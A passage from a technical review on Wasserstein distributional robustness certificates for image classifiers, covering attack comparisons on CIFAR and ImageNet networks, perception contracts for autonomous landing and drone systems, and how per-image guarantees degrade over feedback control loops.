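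The linear program can also use candidates from other attacks. The table gives mean accuracy at order 2, with distance measured by the largest pixel change. For the middle column, the search by Bai and colleagues is run at the stated radius and at four times that radius, then refined by bisection and followed by the linear program.

| Data | Networks | Radius | Attack by Bai and colleagues | Their search plus linear program | Nearby-error search plus linear program |
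|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 45.56% | 33.63% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 23.24% | 14.21% | 9.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 4/255 | 35.10% | 25.06% | 17.71% |

The new search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks at order 2, except for one undefended CIFAR-10 network that every attack reduced to zero. The gains come from bisection as well as the linear program. Adding bisection to the other attacks lowered their mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at orders 1 and 2, because an error closer to the original image uses less of the budget and leaves more for other images.

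The measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 depends heavily on the threat model and the attack. The network classifies 84.59% of clean images correctly and 55.54% under the pointwise attack AutoAttack. At Wasserstein order 2, accuracy is 46.71% under the attack by Bai and colleagues and 25.19% under the new attack. At order 1, it falls to 12.89%. The earlier distributional results for RobustBench networks therefore greatly overstated their robustness.

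The new search is less suited to pointwise attacks, where finding the nearest error matters only for images close to the limit. On the same network it left 58.54% accuracy at order infinity, three percentage points more than AutoAttack. But it took only 4 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 104 minutes for AutoAttack.

### Estimating accuracy from the loss

Bai and colleagues also propose a quick estimate of how much accuracy survives an attack. Let A be the clean accuracy, A_δ the worst-case accuracy at radius δ, V(0) the average loss and V(δ) the worst-case average loss. Let C and W be the average losses on correctly and incorrectly classified images before the attack. Under their assumptions, as δ shrinks,

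A − A_δ ≤ (V(δ) − V(0))/(W − C) + o(δ)

Turning a typical correct prediction into a typical error raises the loss by W − C, so a limited rise in the loss allows only a limited number of new errors. For example, if A = 90%, C = 0.2 and W = 2.2, then V(0) = 0.4. If the worst-case loss is 0.6, the loss rises by 0.2, so accuracy falls by at most 0.2/2 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

However, an efficient adversary produces atypical errors. It can push an image just across the decision boundary, where cross-entropy may rise only from 0.6 to 0.7, and so cause many more errors for the same rise in loss. The theorem excludes this by assuming that no admissible attack changes the distribution of the correctly classified images, or that of the misclassified ones, by more than o(δ). Taken literally, this assumption also excludes an attack that shifts all the images by δ in one direction without changing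 any prediction. The result is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a certificate.

The estimate's main advantage is speed. When the first-order expansion replaces V(δ), the estimate takes 0.17 to 1.46 seconds for 100 images, depending on the network, while AutoAttack takes 175 to 2,369 seconds. The estimate worked well at small radii in tests on 60 networks with distance measured by the largest pixel change and on 20 with Euclidean distance.

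For pointwise attacks at 8/255, however, some of the lower bounds on accuracy were higher than the accuracy measured under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's result is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, so those lower bounds were wrong. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the expansion, which underestimates the worst-case loss at that radius. A longer attack gives a better estimate of V(δ), but it can still miss the maximum.

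### Bracketing the true error rate

For the same model, data, transport cost and budget, an attack and a valid certificate must satisfy

error rate under attack ≤ worst-case error rate ≤ certified error rate

The knapsack formula can give both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case error rate. The distance to an error found by an attack is at least d, the true distance to the nearest error, so using it in the formula gives the lower bound. A verified radius within which no error exists is at most d, so using it gives the upper bound.

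In the example with distances of 0, 1, 2 and 10, suppose the attack finds errors only at twice the true distances. It can then move the 4% at distance 1 and another 0.5% at distance 2, which with the 1% already misclassified gives an error rate of 5.5%. If a verification method can guarantee only half the true distances, the same budget moves the 4% and another 8%, for a bound of 13%. The true worst case of 8% lies between the two.

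If an attack causes a higher error rate than the certificate allows, the certificate is wrong, usually because the inner maximization stopped too early or the budget is in the wrong units. The comparison should use the certificate for the ball around the test set, without the sampling term, which could hide a small violation. Comparing the losses before converting them to error rates also helps, because the slack from dividing by log 2 can hide a larger violation.

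A wide gap is harder to interpret, because the certificate may be loose or the attack may be weak. The ResNet-18 results suggest improving the attack first, because a better search and allocation raised the lower bound on the network's worst-case error rate from 53.29% to 74.81%. Any certificate that puts this rate below 74.81% at order 2 and a radius of 8/255 must be wrong.

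## Writing the certificate into a perception contract

A certified error rate helps a control engineer only if it counts the errors that endanger the vehicle. A neural network that estimates position from camera images is almost never exactly right, but most of its errors are harmless. A perception contract specifies which outputs the control system can tolerate in each true state of the vehicle. A Wasserstein certificate can then bound the probability of an output that the contract does not allow.

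### Conformance and correctness

Let s be the true state of a vehicle, such as its position and heading. Let x be the camera image and h(x) the perception output. A perception contract M assigns to each state s a set M(s) of allowed outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two conditions over a chosen range of states and environments (for example, lighting conditions):

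1. Conformance: in every state s and every environment in the range, the real output lies in M(s).
2. Correctness: the vehicle meets its safety requirement even if the controller receives an arbitrary output from M(s) at each step.

Suppose a car is s meters from the center of its lane and must stay within 1 meter of it. The camera network estimates the offset as ŝ = s + u, where u is the error, and the controller moves the car to s − ŝ/2. The next offset is then (s − u)/2, which is within the 1-meter limit whenever |u| ≤ 2 − |s|. A correct contract can therefore allow an error of 2 meters at the center of the lane but only 1 meter at the edge. Increasing the allowed error M(s) makes it easier for the network to conform to the contract but harder for the contract to be correct.

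Li and colleagues prove that the two conditions together make the real system safe, provided that the range of states includes every state the system can reach. If the vehicle is in a state s that the model with M can also reach, conformance means that the real output is in M(s). The model allows every output in M(s), so it can also reach the vehicle's next state. By induction, the real vehicle only visits states that the model can reach, and correctness means that all of those states are safe.

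The proviso requires knowing where the vehicle can go before proving where it goes, which looks circular. Li and colleagues answer that a very crude overestimate of the reachable states is enough to start with. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) avoid the problem by imposing both conditions on a set of safe states that no allowed output can make the vehicle leave. In the lane example, this set is |s| ≤ 1.

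### Two flight systems

Li and colleagues applied contracts to two simulated aircraft. AutoLand guides an airplane to a runway from 2.3 km away. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm uses them to compute the airplane's position and orientation. DroneRace flies a quadrotor through a series of gates, using a particle filter that compares camera images with a model of the room.

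Their algorithm learns a contract from data in three steps:

1. Draw n pairs of a state and an environment from a sampling distribution D, and run the perception system on each.
2. Fit the center of M(s) by regression, which predicts the output from the true state.
3. Fit the radius of M(s) by quantile regression, which looks for a function of the state that exceeds a chosen share of the distances between outputs and centers.

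This replaces the requirement of conformance in every state with a probability p, the chance that the output lies in M(s) when D generates the state and environment. If a share p̂ of the sample conforms, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

A second algorithm then computes the states the vehicle could reach under the contract. If any violate the safety requirement, it splits the set of starting states, removes environments in which perception works poorly, and learns a new contract. AutoLand needed 12 such refinements and DroneRace needed 23.

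| | AutoLand | DroneRace |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | ambient light, angle of the sun | fog, ambient light |
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Margin and confidence | 1 point, 99.9% | 2 points, 99% |
| Samples needed | about 34,500 (40,000 used) | 5,756 |
| Conformance on the training sample | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
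| Safe flights in the remaining environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in the removed environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The reachability calculation establishes correctness for the remaining environments. In one environment that the algorithm removed for AutoLand, the ambient light was nearly normal, but sun glare hid the key points. For a wider set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead of a contract, and all 30 simulated flights from it were unsafe.

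Conformance has weaker support, because the safety theorem requires it in every state and the data support only a probability of 90% or 70%. One of the 30 safe AutoLand flights left the computed set of reachable states. Li and colleagues' use of Hoeffding's inequality is also questionable, because the inequality applies to a contract chosen independently of the sample, but they fit the contract and measure its conformance on the same sample. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) studies the reverse map, from an estimate to a set that should contain the true value. When the map is learned from the same data used to measure its error, their error bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of the number of network parameters. Measuring conformance on fresh data would avoid this term.

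Conformance also depends on the sampling distribution. With the same network and contract, AutoLand's conformance rose from 92.4% to 98.6% when the data came from simulated flights. Another change in distribution could lower it. Li and colleagues say that their approach makes sense only if the sampling distribution remains the same in deployment.

### Conformance under every distribution in the ball

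In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues note that nobody had investigated perception contracts under a change in the visual distribution. They propose collecting data in the new environment and computing the probability that an earlier model of the system still covers that environment. A Wasserstein certificate requires no such data, but it covers the new environment only if the shift stays within the budget.

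No published paper appears to connect perception contracts with Wasserstein certificates directly. The contract theorem, the duality formula and the statistical inequalities are published results. This section combines them through short derivations, and nobody seems to have tested the combination on a real perception system.

A data point is now a pair (x, s), with the true state s in place of the label. Changing the state has infinite transport cost, so the ball contains distributions with the same mix of states but different images. The bad event is a contract violation, meaning h(x) lies outside M(s). The event-probability formula gives the highest violation rate in the ball, and one minus this rate is a lower bound on conformance for every distribution in the ball.

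The earlier example with four groups of images applies here if d is the smallest change to an image that pushes the output outside M(s). One percent of the images already violate the contract, 4% are at distance 1 from a violation, and the rest are at distance 2 or more. With distance as the transport cost, conformance is 99% on the original data, and worst-case conformance falls to 92% at a budget of 0.1. A 95% requirement is met only for budgets up to 0.04, which is just enough to move the whole 4% into violation.

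These figures describe a ball around the sample. For 10,000 independent held-out images and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding correction of 1.2 percentage points lowers the guarantee at a budget of 0.1 to 90.8%, and lowers the largest budget that still guarantees 95% from 0.04 to about 0.028. Both corrected figures require choosing the penalty γ before looking at the held-out images (½ for the first and 1 for the second).

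The guarantee requires a proven lower bound on d for each image, which is the hard part. One way to get it is to limit how fast the output can change. Suppose the output moves by at most 0.1 meters per unit of image distance. If an image has an error of 0.3 meters and the tolerance is 1 meter, the error can grow by 0.7 meters, so the nearest violation is at least 7 units away. For deep networks, the provable limit on the rate of change may be far too high for this to help.

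*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) needs no such limit. It randomizes the input to any base model and certifies the resulting accuracy under Wasserstein shifts. If an output counts as correct whenever it lies in M(s), certified accuracy is certified conformance. The guarantee applies to the randomized system, so the vehicle must use that system.

The nearest published result concerns reachable sets, the sets of states that a system can get to over time. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) learn such sets from sampled trajectories. They bound the probability that a new trajectory leaves the sets, for every distribution within an order-1 Wasserstein distance μ of the original. The bound is μ/R plus an upper limit on the share of trajectories that a perturbation of size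 R could push out of the sets.

The same reasoning bounds how often a contract is violated. An image that moves by at most R can violate the contract only if it started within R of a violation. If the average movement is μ, at most a share μ/R of the images can move farther than R. The violation rate is therefore at most the share of images that start within R of a violation, plus μ/R. In the four-group example, choosing R just under 2 gives 5% + 5% = 10%, compared with the exact worst case of 8%. This bound is looser, but it only requires checking each image at a single radius, which is what many tools for verifying pointwise robustness do.

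Widening the contract's tolerance can also preserve its conformance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a threshold that a score, such as the perception error, stays below with a given probability. If the shift changes each score by at most η, raising the threshold by η preserves that probability. Suppose 95% of errors in the lane example are below 0.7 meters and the shift adds at most 0.2 meters. A tolerance of 0.9 meters then still has 95% conformance, and the contract is correct because 0.9 is less than 1. If the shift could add 0.4 meters, the tolerance would have to be 1.1 meters, which is too large at the edge of the lane. This method requires a limit on the movement of every score (order infinity), so a budget on average movement is not enough.

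### From mean squared error to violations

A certificate for the mean squared error also bounds the violation rate. If the contract allows errors of up to r, every violation contributes more than r² to the mean, so Markov's inequality gives

share of violations ≤ mean squared error / r²

The certified mean squared error holds for every distribution in the ball, so the bound it implies on the fraction of large errors does too. If the certified mean squared error is 0.04 m², at most 4% of outputs can be wrong by more than 1 meter, and at most 16% by more than 0.5 meters. For a tolerance of 0.2 meters, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

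This route has the advantage that squared error is smooth if the network is smooth, so the earlier concavity condition on γ applies. The drawback is that Markov's inequality allows for the worst case, in which 4% of errors are barely over 1 meter and the rest are zero. If the errors were normally distributed with the same mean square and no bias, fewer than one in a million would exceed 1 meter, and about 1.2% would exceed 0.5 meters.

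A contract whose tolerance varies with the state needs a different loss, the squared ratio of the error to the tolerance in that state. This loss exceeds 1 on every violation, so its certified average is an upper bound on the violation rate. In the lane example, an error of 0.5 meters contributes 0.25 at the edge of the lane but only 0.06 at the center. As with cross-entropy, capping each surrogate before averaging gives a tighter bound, and the cap here is 1.

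### Averages and individual states

The original contract must hold in every state, while the certificate bounds an average over states. Suppose 5% of the images come from the final moments before touchdown. Perception could violate the contract in every one of those images and still reach 92% conformance, because those violations make up only five of the permitted eight percentage points. More generally, if a region of the state space contains a share w of the data and the overall violation rate is at most v, the rate inside the region can be as high as v/w. For v = 8% and w = 10%, that is 80%.

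A high average is therefore not enough to establish the safety theorem, because a single violation breaks the theorem's induction. Violations also add up over many time steps, and feedback changes the states that the vehicle visits.

A perception system calibrated on average over a fixed distribution of states can fail often once a planner uses it to choose a path, because the robot then visits a different mix of states. In the navigation experiments in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), misdetections occurred in 54% or 64% of runs with such a system, depending on one planner setting. The paper's own method, designed to withstand this change, had rates of 0% and 2%. Miao and colleagues used contracts to correct perception in a simulated cruise control system. Their method restored safety in 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios, and they suggest that conformance violations may explain the other 12.

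### A certificate for each region

A natural repair is to divide the state space into regions, certify each one separately, and report the highest violation rate. No mixture of the regions can have a higher rate, so the guarantee also covers changes in how often the vehicle visits each region, which the original ball excludes. The regions can divide environments as well as states, for instance by sun angle.

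Each region needs its own budget. If a region holds a tenth of the data, a global budget of 0.1 allows an average movement of 1 within it, because the adversary can leave the rest of the data unchanged. Certifying that region at a budget of 0.1 would cover average movements of only up to 0.1.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) bound perception error by region, without distribution shift. For each region i, they take the largest error on each trajectory's visit and choose a bound that a new trajectory's largest error exceeds with probability at most αᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that a new trajectory's error stays within the bounds in all its regions is at least 1 − Σαᵢ. On a simulated car climbing a hill and a small racing car, these bounds gave much smaller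 reachable sets than time-varying bounds.

Their method also needs more data as the number of regions grows. A finite bound for region i requires at least 1/αᵢ − 1 trajectories through it. With a total failure probability of 5%, a single region needs 19 trajectories, while ten regions that split this probability equally need 199 each.

A Wasserstein certificate requires ln(K/δ)/(2ε²) images per region, by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over K regions, where ε is the margin and 1 − δ is the overall confidence. The table uses a margin of one percentage point and an overall confidence of 95%.

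| Regions | Images per region | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 84,000 | 84 billion |

A grid with ten cells along each of AutoLand's six state variables would have a million regions. These totals assume that a simulator can generate images for any region on demand. If the images come from ordinary flights and 0.1% of them fall in a given region, collecting 30,000 images of that region takes 30 million images overall. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) mentions a similar difficulty with conditional value-at-risk, which can require billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

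Even with small regions, the guarantee within each one is still about an average, so this fix never quite restores the original guarantee for every state. A practical compromise is to use small regions where the tolerance is tight, such as near touchdown, and large ones elsewhere.

### What the clause must record

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that probabilistic results about a neural network can support a contract only if their assumptions about inputs, model fidelity and statistics are explicit, and that these assumptions must stay attached when engineers combine components. For the four-group example, the clause could look like this:

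| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | The source of 10,000 independent held-out landing images, with its mix of states, places and weather |
| Transport cost | Euclidean distance between images; infinite if the true state changes |
| Budget | Average distance of 0.1 |
| Loss | 1 if the output lies outside M(s), otherwise 0 |
| Guarantee | Conformance of at least 90.8% |
| Confidence | 95% over the draw of the held-out images |
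| Inner problem | Proved lower bound on each image's distance to a violation |

The 90.8% conformance is the share of outputs that lie in the allowed set, and the 95% confidence is the probability that the held-out sample was representative enough for that statement to be true. Multiplying the two numbers or quoting only one would misstate the guarantee.

The clause should also state how the budget was chosen. Long and colleagues point out that if the radius is chosen by rule of thumb, the guarantee still covers every distribution in the ball around the sample, but it no longer covers the true distribution with high probability. In deployment, likewise, the clause holds only if the actual shift is within the budget.

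The last entry determines whether the clause is a guarantee. Without a proof, the clause should describe the reported conformance as a test result.

The clause applies to only one version of the network, so engineers have to compute the certificate again after retraining. Zheng and colleagues note that engineers may not have to verify the whole system again if the new network satisfies the same contract and the other interface requirements still hold.

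## Carrying the guarantee through a control loop

A perception contract and a certified violation rate both apply to one output at a time. A landing airplane relies on hundreds of outputs, and each one affects the airplane's path and therefore the next camera images. A guarantee for the whole flight has to account for both the number of outputs and this feedback.

### The cost of repetition

Let v be an upper bound on the probability of a contract violation at each step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it gives

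P(any violation in T steps) ≤ Tv

Keeping this bound below 5% over 100 steps requires v below 0.05%. In the four-group example, the certified violation rate was 8% at a budget of 0.1, which gives a useless bound of 800%. A smaller budget would not solve the problem, because 1% of those images violate the contract even without any shift.

Certifying a violation rate of 0.05% takes a lot of data and allows only a small distribution shift. Suppose that none of 12,000 independent held-out images lies within a distance R of a violation. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.025% of all images lie that close. By the bound from the previous section, if images move by ρ on average, the violation rate is at most 0.025% + ρ/R. To meet the 0.05% target, the budget ρ can be at most R/4,000. For R = 2 this is 0.0005, which is 200 times smaller than the budget in the example. Hoeffding's inequality would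 need 24 million images for the same sampling margin, because its bound doesn't tighten when violations are rare.

The union bound holds no matter how the steps depend on one another, but it can be far too pessimistic when violations cluster. The table compares it with two extreme cases over 100 steps.

| Violation rate per step | Union bound | Independent violations | Every violation in the same few flights |
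|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 8% | 800% | 99.98% | 8% |

The last column could describe sun glare that spoils every image in some flights and none in the others. If images fail independently, the probability of a violation is barely below the union bound at the lower rate and close to 1 at the higher rate. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so real systems usually fall between these two extremes, but a certificate for single images does not determine where.

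One way to take advantage of clustering is to treat a whole flight as one data point, with a loss of 1 if any output violates the contract. If the distribution does not shift, 59 independent flights with no violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of flights contain a violation. To cover shifts, the transport cost must apply to sequences of images. Moving each of 100 images by 0.1 moves the sequence by a Euclidean distance of 1, and a budget that allows this also allows the adversary to move one image in every flight by 1. If the distance is instead the largest movement of any image in the sequence, moving every image by 0.1 moves the sequence by 0.1.

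### How feedback changes the data

Suppose a careful driver collects the test images for a lane-keeping system and spends 90% of the time near the center of the lane and 10% near the edge. Perception violates the contract in 1% of the images from the center and 20% of those from the edge, so the overall rate is 2.9%. If the automatic controller drifts more and spends 30% of the time near the edge, the violation rate rises to 6.7%, even though the images from each position look the same.

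*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* points out that this problem arises whenever engineers use data collected with one controller to build another. The new controller produces a different distribution of observations, and any statistical guarantee has to account for the difference.

The Wasserstein certificate from the previous section does not cover changes in the mix of states, because it assigns an infinite transport cost to changing a data point's state. Raising the share of time spent near the edge from 10% to 30%, or even to 10.1%, requires changing the state of some data points, so the new distribution is infinitely far away and lies outside a ball of any finite radius.

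### Letting the state move

A finite cost for changing the state brings such shifts inside the ball. With distance as the cost, it could be

c((x, s), (x′, s′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ‖s − s′‖

where κ is the price of moving the state by one meter. In the lane example, a fifth of the data moves from the center to the edge. If these are 0.8 meters apart and κ = 1, the state change requires a budget of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

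However, this cost lets the adversary change the recorded position without changing the image. If the contract tolerates errors of up to 1 meter, moving the recorded position by slightly more than that turns a perfect output into a violation. A budget of 0.16 is enough to do this to almost 16% of the data. The certified violation rate would be at least that high even for a perfect network, while the actual rate in the example is 6.7%. Raising κ increases the cost of changing the recorded position, but the budget needed to cover the real change grows by the same factor.

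The adversary can be restricted to consistent state-image pairs by letting it move only the state and using a simulator to generate the image from that state. This removes the artificial violations, but the certificate is only as reliable as the simulator.

### Guarantees for every state

The alternative is to make the guarantee conditional on the state, for example with the regional certificates from the previous section. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) explains why this works by distinguishing two kinds of shift. Control-based shift changes how often the system visits each state, while deployment shift changes the probabilities of the perception outputs within a state. Control-based shift therefore does not affect a guarantee that is conditional on the state.

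Such a guarantee still weakens as the number of steps grows. If the probability of a violation is at most v at every step, whatever happened before, the probability of no violation in T steps is at least (1 − v)ᵀ. For this bound to be at least 95% over 100 steps, v can be at most 0.051%, almost the same as the 0.05% that the union bound allows.

Conditions that last for the whole trip can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose fog makes the controller steer toward the edge of the lane. Images from the edge will then be foggy more often than in the test data, so the violation rate there rises even though the weather is the same on average. The state would have to include the fog, or the guarantee would have to hold in each environment separately.

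*Perceive With Confidence* does the latter for a robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A pretrained network draws boxes around the chairs, and a calibration step enlarges the boxes to make up for the network's errors. The researchers simulated 400 rooms and ran the network from the same 2,000 robot configurations in each. For each room, they found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes cover every visible chair from all 2,000 configurations. They then chose an enlargement large enough for at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms.

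This guarantee needs no union bound over time. If the enlarged boxes in a room are correct from every configuration, they are correct at every step of any path through those configurations. The guarantee requires the new rooms to come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms and the obstacles to stay still. A planner could visit positions outside the sampled set, so the researchers had their planner use the same samples.

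For comparison, they calibrated another system to limit misdetections to 15% on average over rooms and positions. This required enlarging the boxes by only 0.05 meters, compared with 0.75 meters for the worst-position method. They then tested both in 100 new rooms with two versions of the planner, one of which put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. A run counted as a misdetection if the space the robot considered free ever overlapped a chair.

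| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a collision | Runs with a misdetection | Shift in visited states (Kullback–Leibler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 1 | 14% | 54% | 2.09 |
| Average position | 10 | 2% | 64% | 2.72 |
| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| Worst position | 10 | 0% | 2% | 2.04 |

The paper attributes the failures of the average-position system to feedback, but repetition probably contributes too. The calibration limited misdetections per position to 15%, while the test counted runs with at least one. Five independent chances at 15% each give a 56% chance of at least one misdetection, even if the states visited don't change. The comparison between the two planners is better evidence of feedback, because only the planner changed, and misdetections rose along with the measured shift. Collisions fell from 14% to 2% in the same comparison,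 so a higher rate of contract violations does not always mean more accidents.

The worst-position method also worked on a real four-legged robot, which completed 90% of 30 trials safely. With average-position calibration, the robot had misdetections in all 30 trials and hit a chair in half of them. However, because the worst-position method uses larger boxes, the robot reached its goal slightly less often in simulation than with the other methods.

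### Keeping the system near its training data

A controller can also limit the shift that it causes. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* proves this for systems with known linear dynamics, using two inequalities. Let E be the largest perception error during a run, and let D be the largest distance between the system's state and the corresponding training state. Then

E ≤ R₀ + S·D

D ≤ D₀ + g·E

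R₀ is the largest error on the training data, and S limits how much the error can grow per unit of distance from those data. D₀ is the value D would have without perception errors. The gain g is the largest displacement that the closed loop can produce per unit of perception error. If gS is less than 1, substituting one inequality into the other gives

D ≤ (D₀ + gR₀)/(1 − gS) and E ≤ (R₀ + S·D₀)/(1 − gS)

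The printed bound on E omits the factor S before D₀, which can make it too low when S is greater than 1. The limit S only has to hold within some radius r of the training data, so the bound on D must not exceed r.

The earlier lane-keeping controller moves the car by half its estimated offset, so an error u displaces the car by u/2 after one step, and this displacement halves at each later step. If the error has size u at every step, the displacements add up to at most u, so g = 1. With R₀ = 0.1 meters, S = 0.5 and D₀ = 0.2 meters, the car stays within 0.6 meters of its training data and the perception error stays below 0.4 meters.

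A controller that moves the car by 1.5 times its estimated offset has a gain of 3. Then gS = 1.5, so the guarantee fails, and the car can in fact move steadily away from the center. If the network overestimates every offset by half, which S = 0.5 permits, the car overshoots the center and its offset grows by 25% at each step. The paper proves that for a class of systems the condition on the gain is necessary as well as sufficient.

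In tests with synthetic images and the driving simulator CARLA, controllers designed with this condition kept the system near the training data, while standard controllers drove it away from the data until perception failed. The theory treats the image as a fixed function of the state, so it does not cover new weather. Estimating S also requires dense samples around each training point, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

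### Newer guarantees for whole runs

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give a guarantee for a whole run and allow for some shift. Peper and colleagues model perception with intervals of probabilities, as do Scarbro and Mangal. Pantazis and Chong use a Wasserstein ball around a distribution of trajectories, and so does *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026). *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety filter, which overrides the usual controller when continuing would be too dangerous.

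| Method | Assumption about the shift | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Peper and colleagues | Perception probabilities stay inside intervals learned earlier; data from the new environment test this | Minimum probability that a run meets its specification |
| Scarbro and Mangal | Perception probabilities in each state stay inside their confidence intervals | Minimum probability of staying safe for H steps |
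| Herceg and Antunes | Disturbance trajectories shift by at most a given order-1 distance | Maximum average cost of a run |
| Pantazis and Chong | State trajectories shift by at most a given order-1 distance | Maximum probability of leaving the estimated reachable sets |
| Cherenson and colleagues | Noise trajectories shift by at most a known order-infinity distance | Minimum probability of staying safe from each decision onward |

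Peper and colleagues divide the states and the perception outputs into cells. For each state cell, they estimate a confidence interval for the probability of each output cell. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of success for any combination of values within these intervals. The validation step estimates how likely the perception probabilities in the new environment are to lie inside the original intervals.

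Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded in every unshifted run. The validation score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the unshifted environment and 0 in ten strongly shifted ones, where the agent succeeded in at most 51% of runs. They left out smaller shifts because they could not conclusively classify them as inside or outside the model.

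The validation score is the median over all cells, so up to half of the cells may have a lower score. The safety theorem requires the probabilities in every cell to lie inside their intervals at once. The probability that they all do can be lower than the lowest single-cell score.

Perception can also vary within a cell, so an interval estimated from one mix of states may be wrong for another. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, estimate this variation with logistic regression and prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. In tests of an automatic braking system, their models were conservative, unlike simpler ones.

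Scarbro and Mangal use similar intervals while the system is running. Their shield tracks every probability distribution over the true state that is consistent with the observations so far. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least p under all of these distributions. If an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one more step with probability at least q, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (pq)ᴴ. With p = 0.95, q = 1 and 20 steps, this lower bound is only 36%.

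On an aircraft taxiing task of 20 steps, 25.5% of runs failed with the new shield, and in another 21.5% the shield blocked every available action. With a shield that tracked a single distribution, the rates were 35.5% and 15.5%. These figures are for the settings with the fewest failures. The new shield was safer but stopped the aircraft more often, and it was too slow for the two largest of the four test problems.

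Confidence intervals offer limited protection against a change in the environment, because their width depends on the amount of data and not on the size of the expected shift. For an output with a probability of 10%, 200 images give a 95% interval of roughly ±4 percentage points, while 20,000 images give ±0.4. Collecting more data from the old environment therefore narrows the interval, which then allows for less change in the probability when the environment changes. This makes the separate validation step of Peper and colleagues important.

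Herceg and Antunes treat the whole sequence of external disturbances in a run as one data point. The controller does not influence these disturbances, so feedback does not shift their distribution. For a linear system, they define the cost of a run as the length of a weighted vector of all its states and control inputs. If the disturbance distribution shifts by an order-1 Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, the average cost rises by at most ρ times the gain from disturbances to cost, so a controller with a smaller gain has a better guarantee.

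The full bound adds this term to the average cost on the training data, plus a statistical term. The bound is PAC-Bayesian, so it applies to a controller drawn at random from a learned distribution, and the statistical term grows as this distribution moves away from one fixed in advance. In a simulation with ten control steps and a radius of 0.08, a shift in the mean disturbance pushed the cost above the ordinary bound at every sample size, but the cost stayed within the robust bound. The robust controller also had a lower cost under the shift. The shift was chosen to fall inside the radius, so the test confirms the theorem but does not show how large real shifts are. The method also assumes that the controller observes the state exactly. Perception errors depend on the state, so one cannot simply treat them as external disturbances.

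Pantazis and Chong use state trajectories as data points, and the distance between trajectories is finite, so a new controller can produce a distribution inside their ball. Their basic guarantee bounds the probability that a new trajectory leaves the estimated sets at any time, so it covers the whole horizon without a union bound. It also allows correlations between steps. An adjustable penalty lets the sets exclude some unusual training trajectories, which makes the sets smaller but weakens the guarantee.

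Allowing for a shift requires a large R, however, because the bound includes an extra term, μ/R, where μ is the average movement and R is the perturbation that the sets must withstand. If a new controller moves each trajectory by up to 0.1 meters at any step, keeping this term at 5% requires R = 2 meters, twice the 1-meter limit on the car's offset in the earlier lane example.

Cherenson and colleagues assume that the noise in a run can move by at most a known distance r, an order-infinity Wasserstein limit. At each step, their filter simulates many runs that follow the usual controller for a while and then switch to a backup controller. It selects the latest switching time at which the estimated failure probability is low enough. Because the simulations include the controllers, they account for the effect of feedback on the states visited.

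The filter requires a larger safety margin to account for the shift. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of noise, a shift of size r can reduce it by at most Lr. For L = 2 meters and r = 0.1, the filter counts every simulated run that comes within 0.2 meters of the unsafe region as a failure. A limit on average movement would not be enough, as with the widened tolerance in the previous section.

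The guarantee also requires a backup controller that keeps the system in a known safe set with high probability. If the backup may fail 1% of the time and the overall target is 95% safety, the simulated part of the run must succeed with probability at least 0.95/0.99, or about 96%. Cherenson and colleagues tested the filter on a simple vehicle model, a racing car and an F-16 fighter jet, and report better trade-offs between safety and performance than baseline methods. The statistical confidence applies to each decision separately, so by the union bound, 95% confidence in all of 100 decisions requires an error probability of 0.05% per decision. If r is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter, but the guarantee then holds only if the actual shift is no larger than the chosen value.

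## How worst-case distributions differ from natural shift

Every guarantee so far holds only if the real shift stays inside the certified ball. Natural shifts come from changes in weather, location, season and sensors, and they rarely resemble the worst-case distribution. Many common shifts are also far larger than the usual radii.

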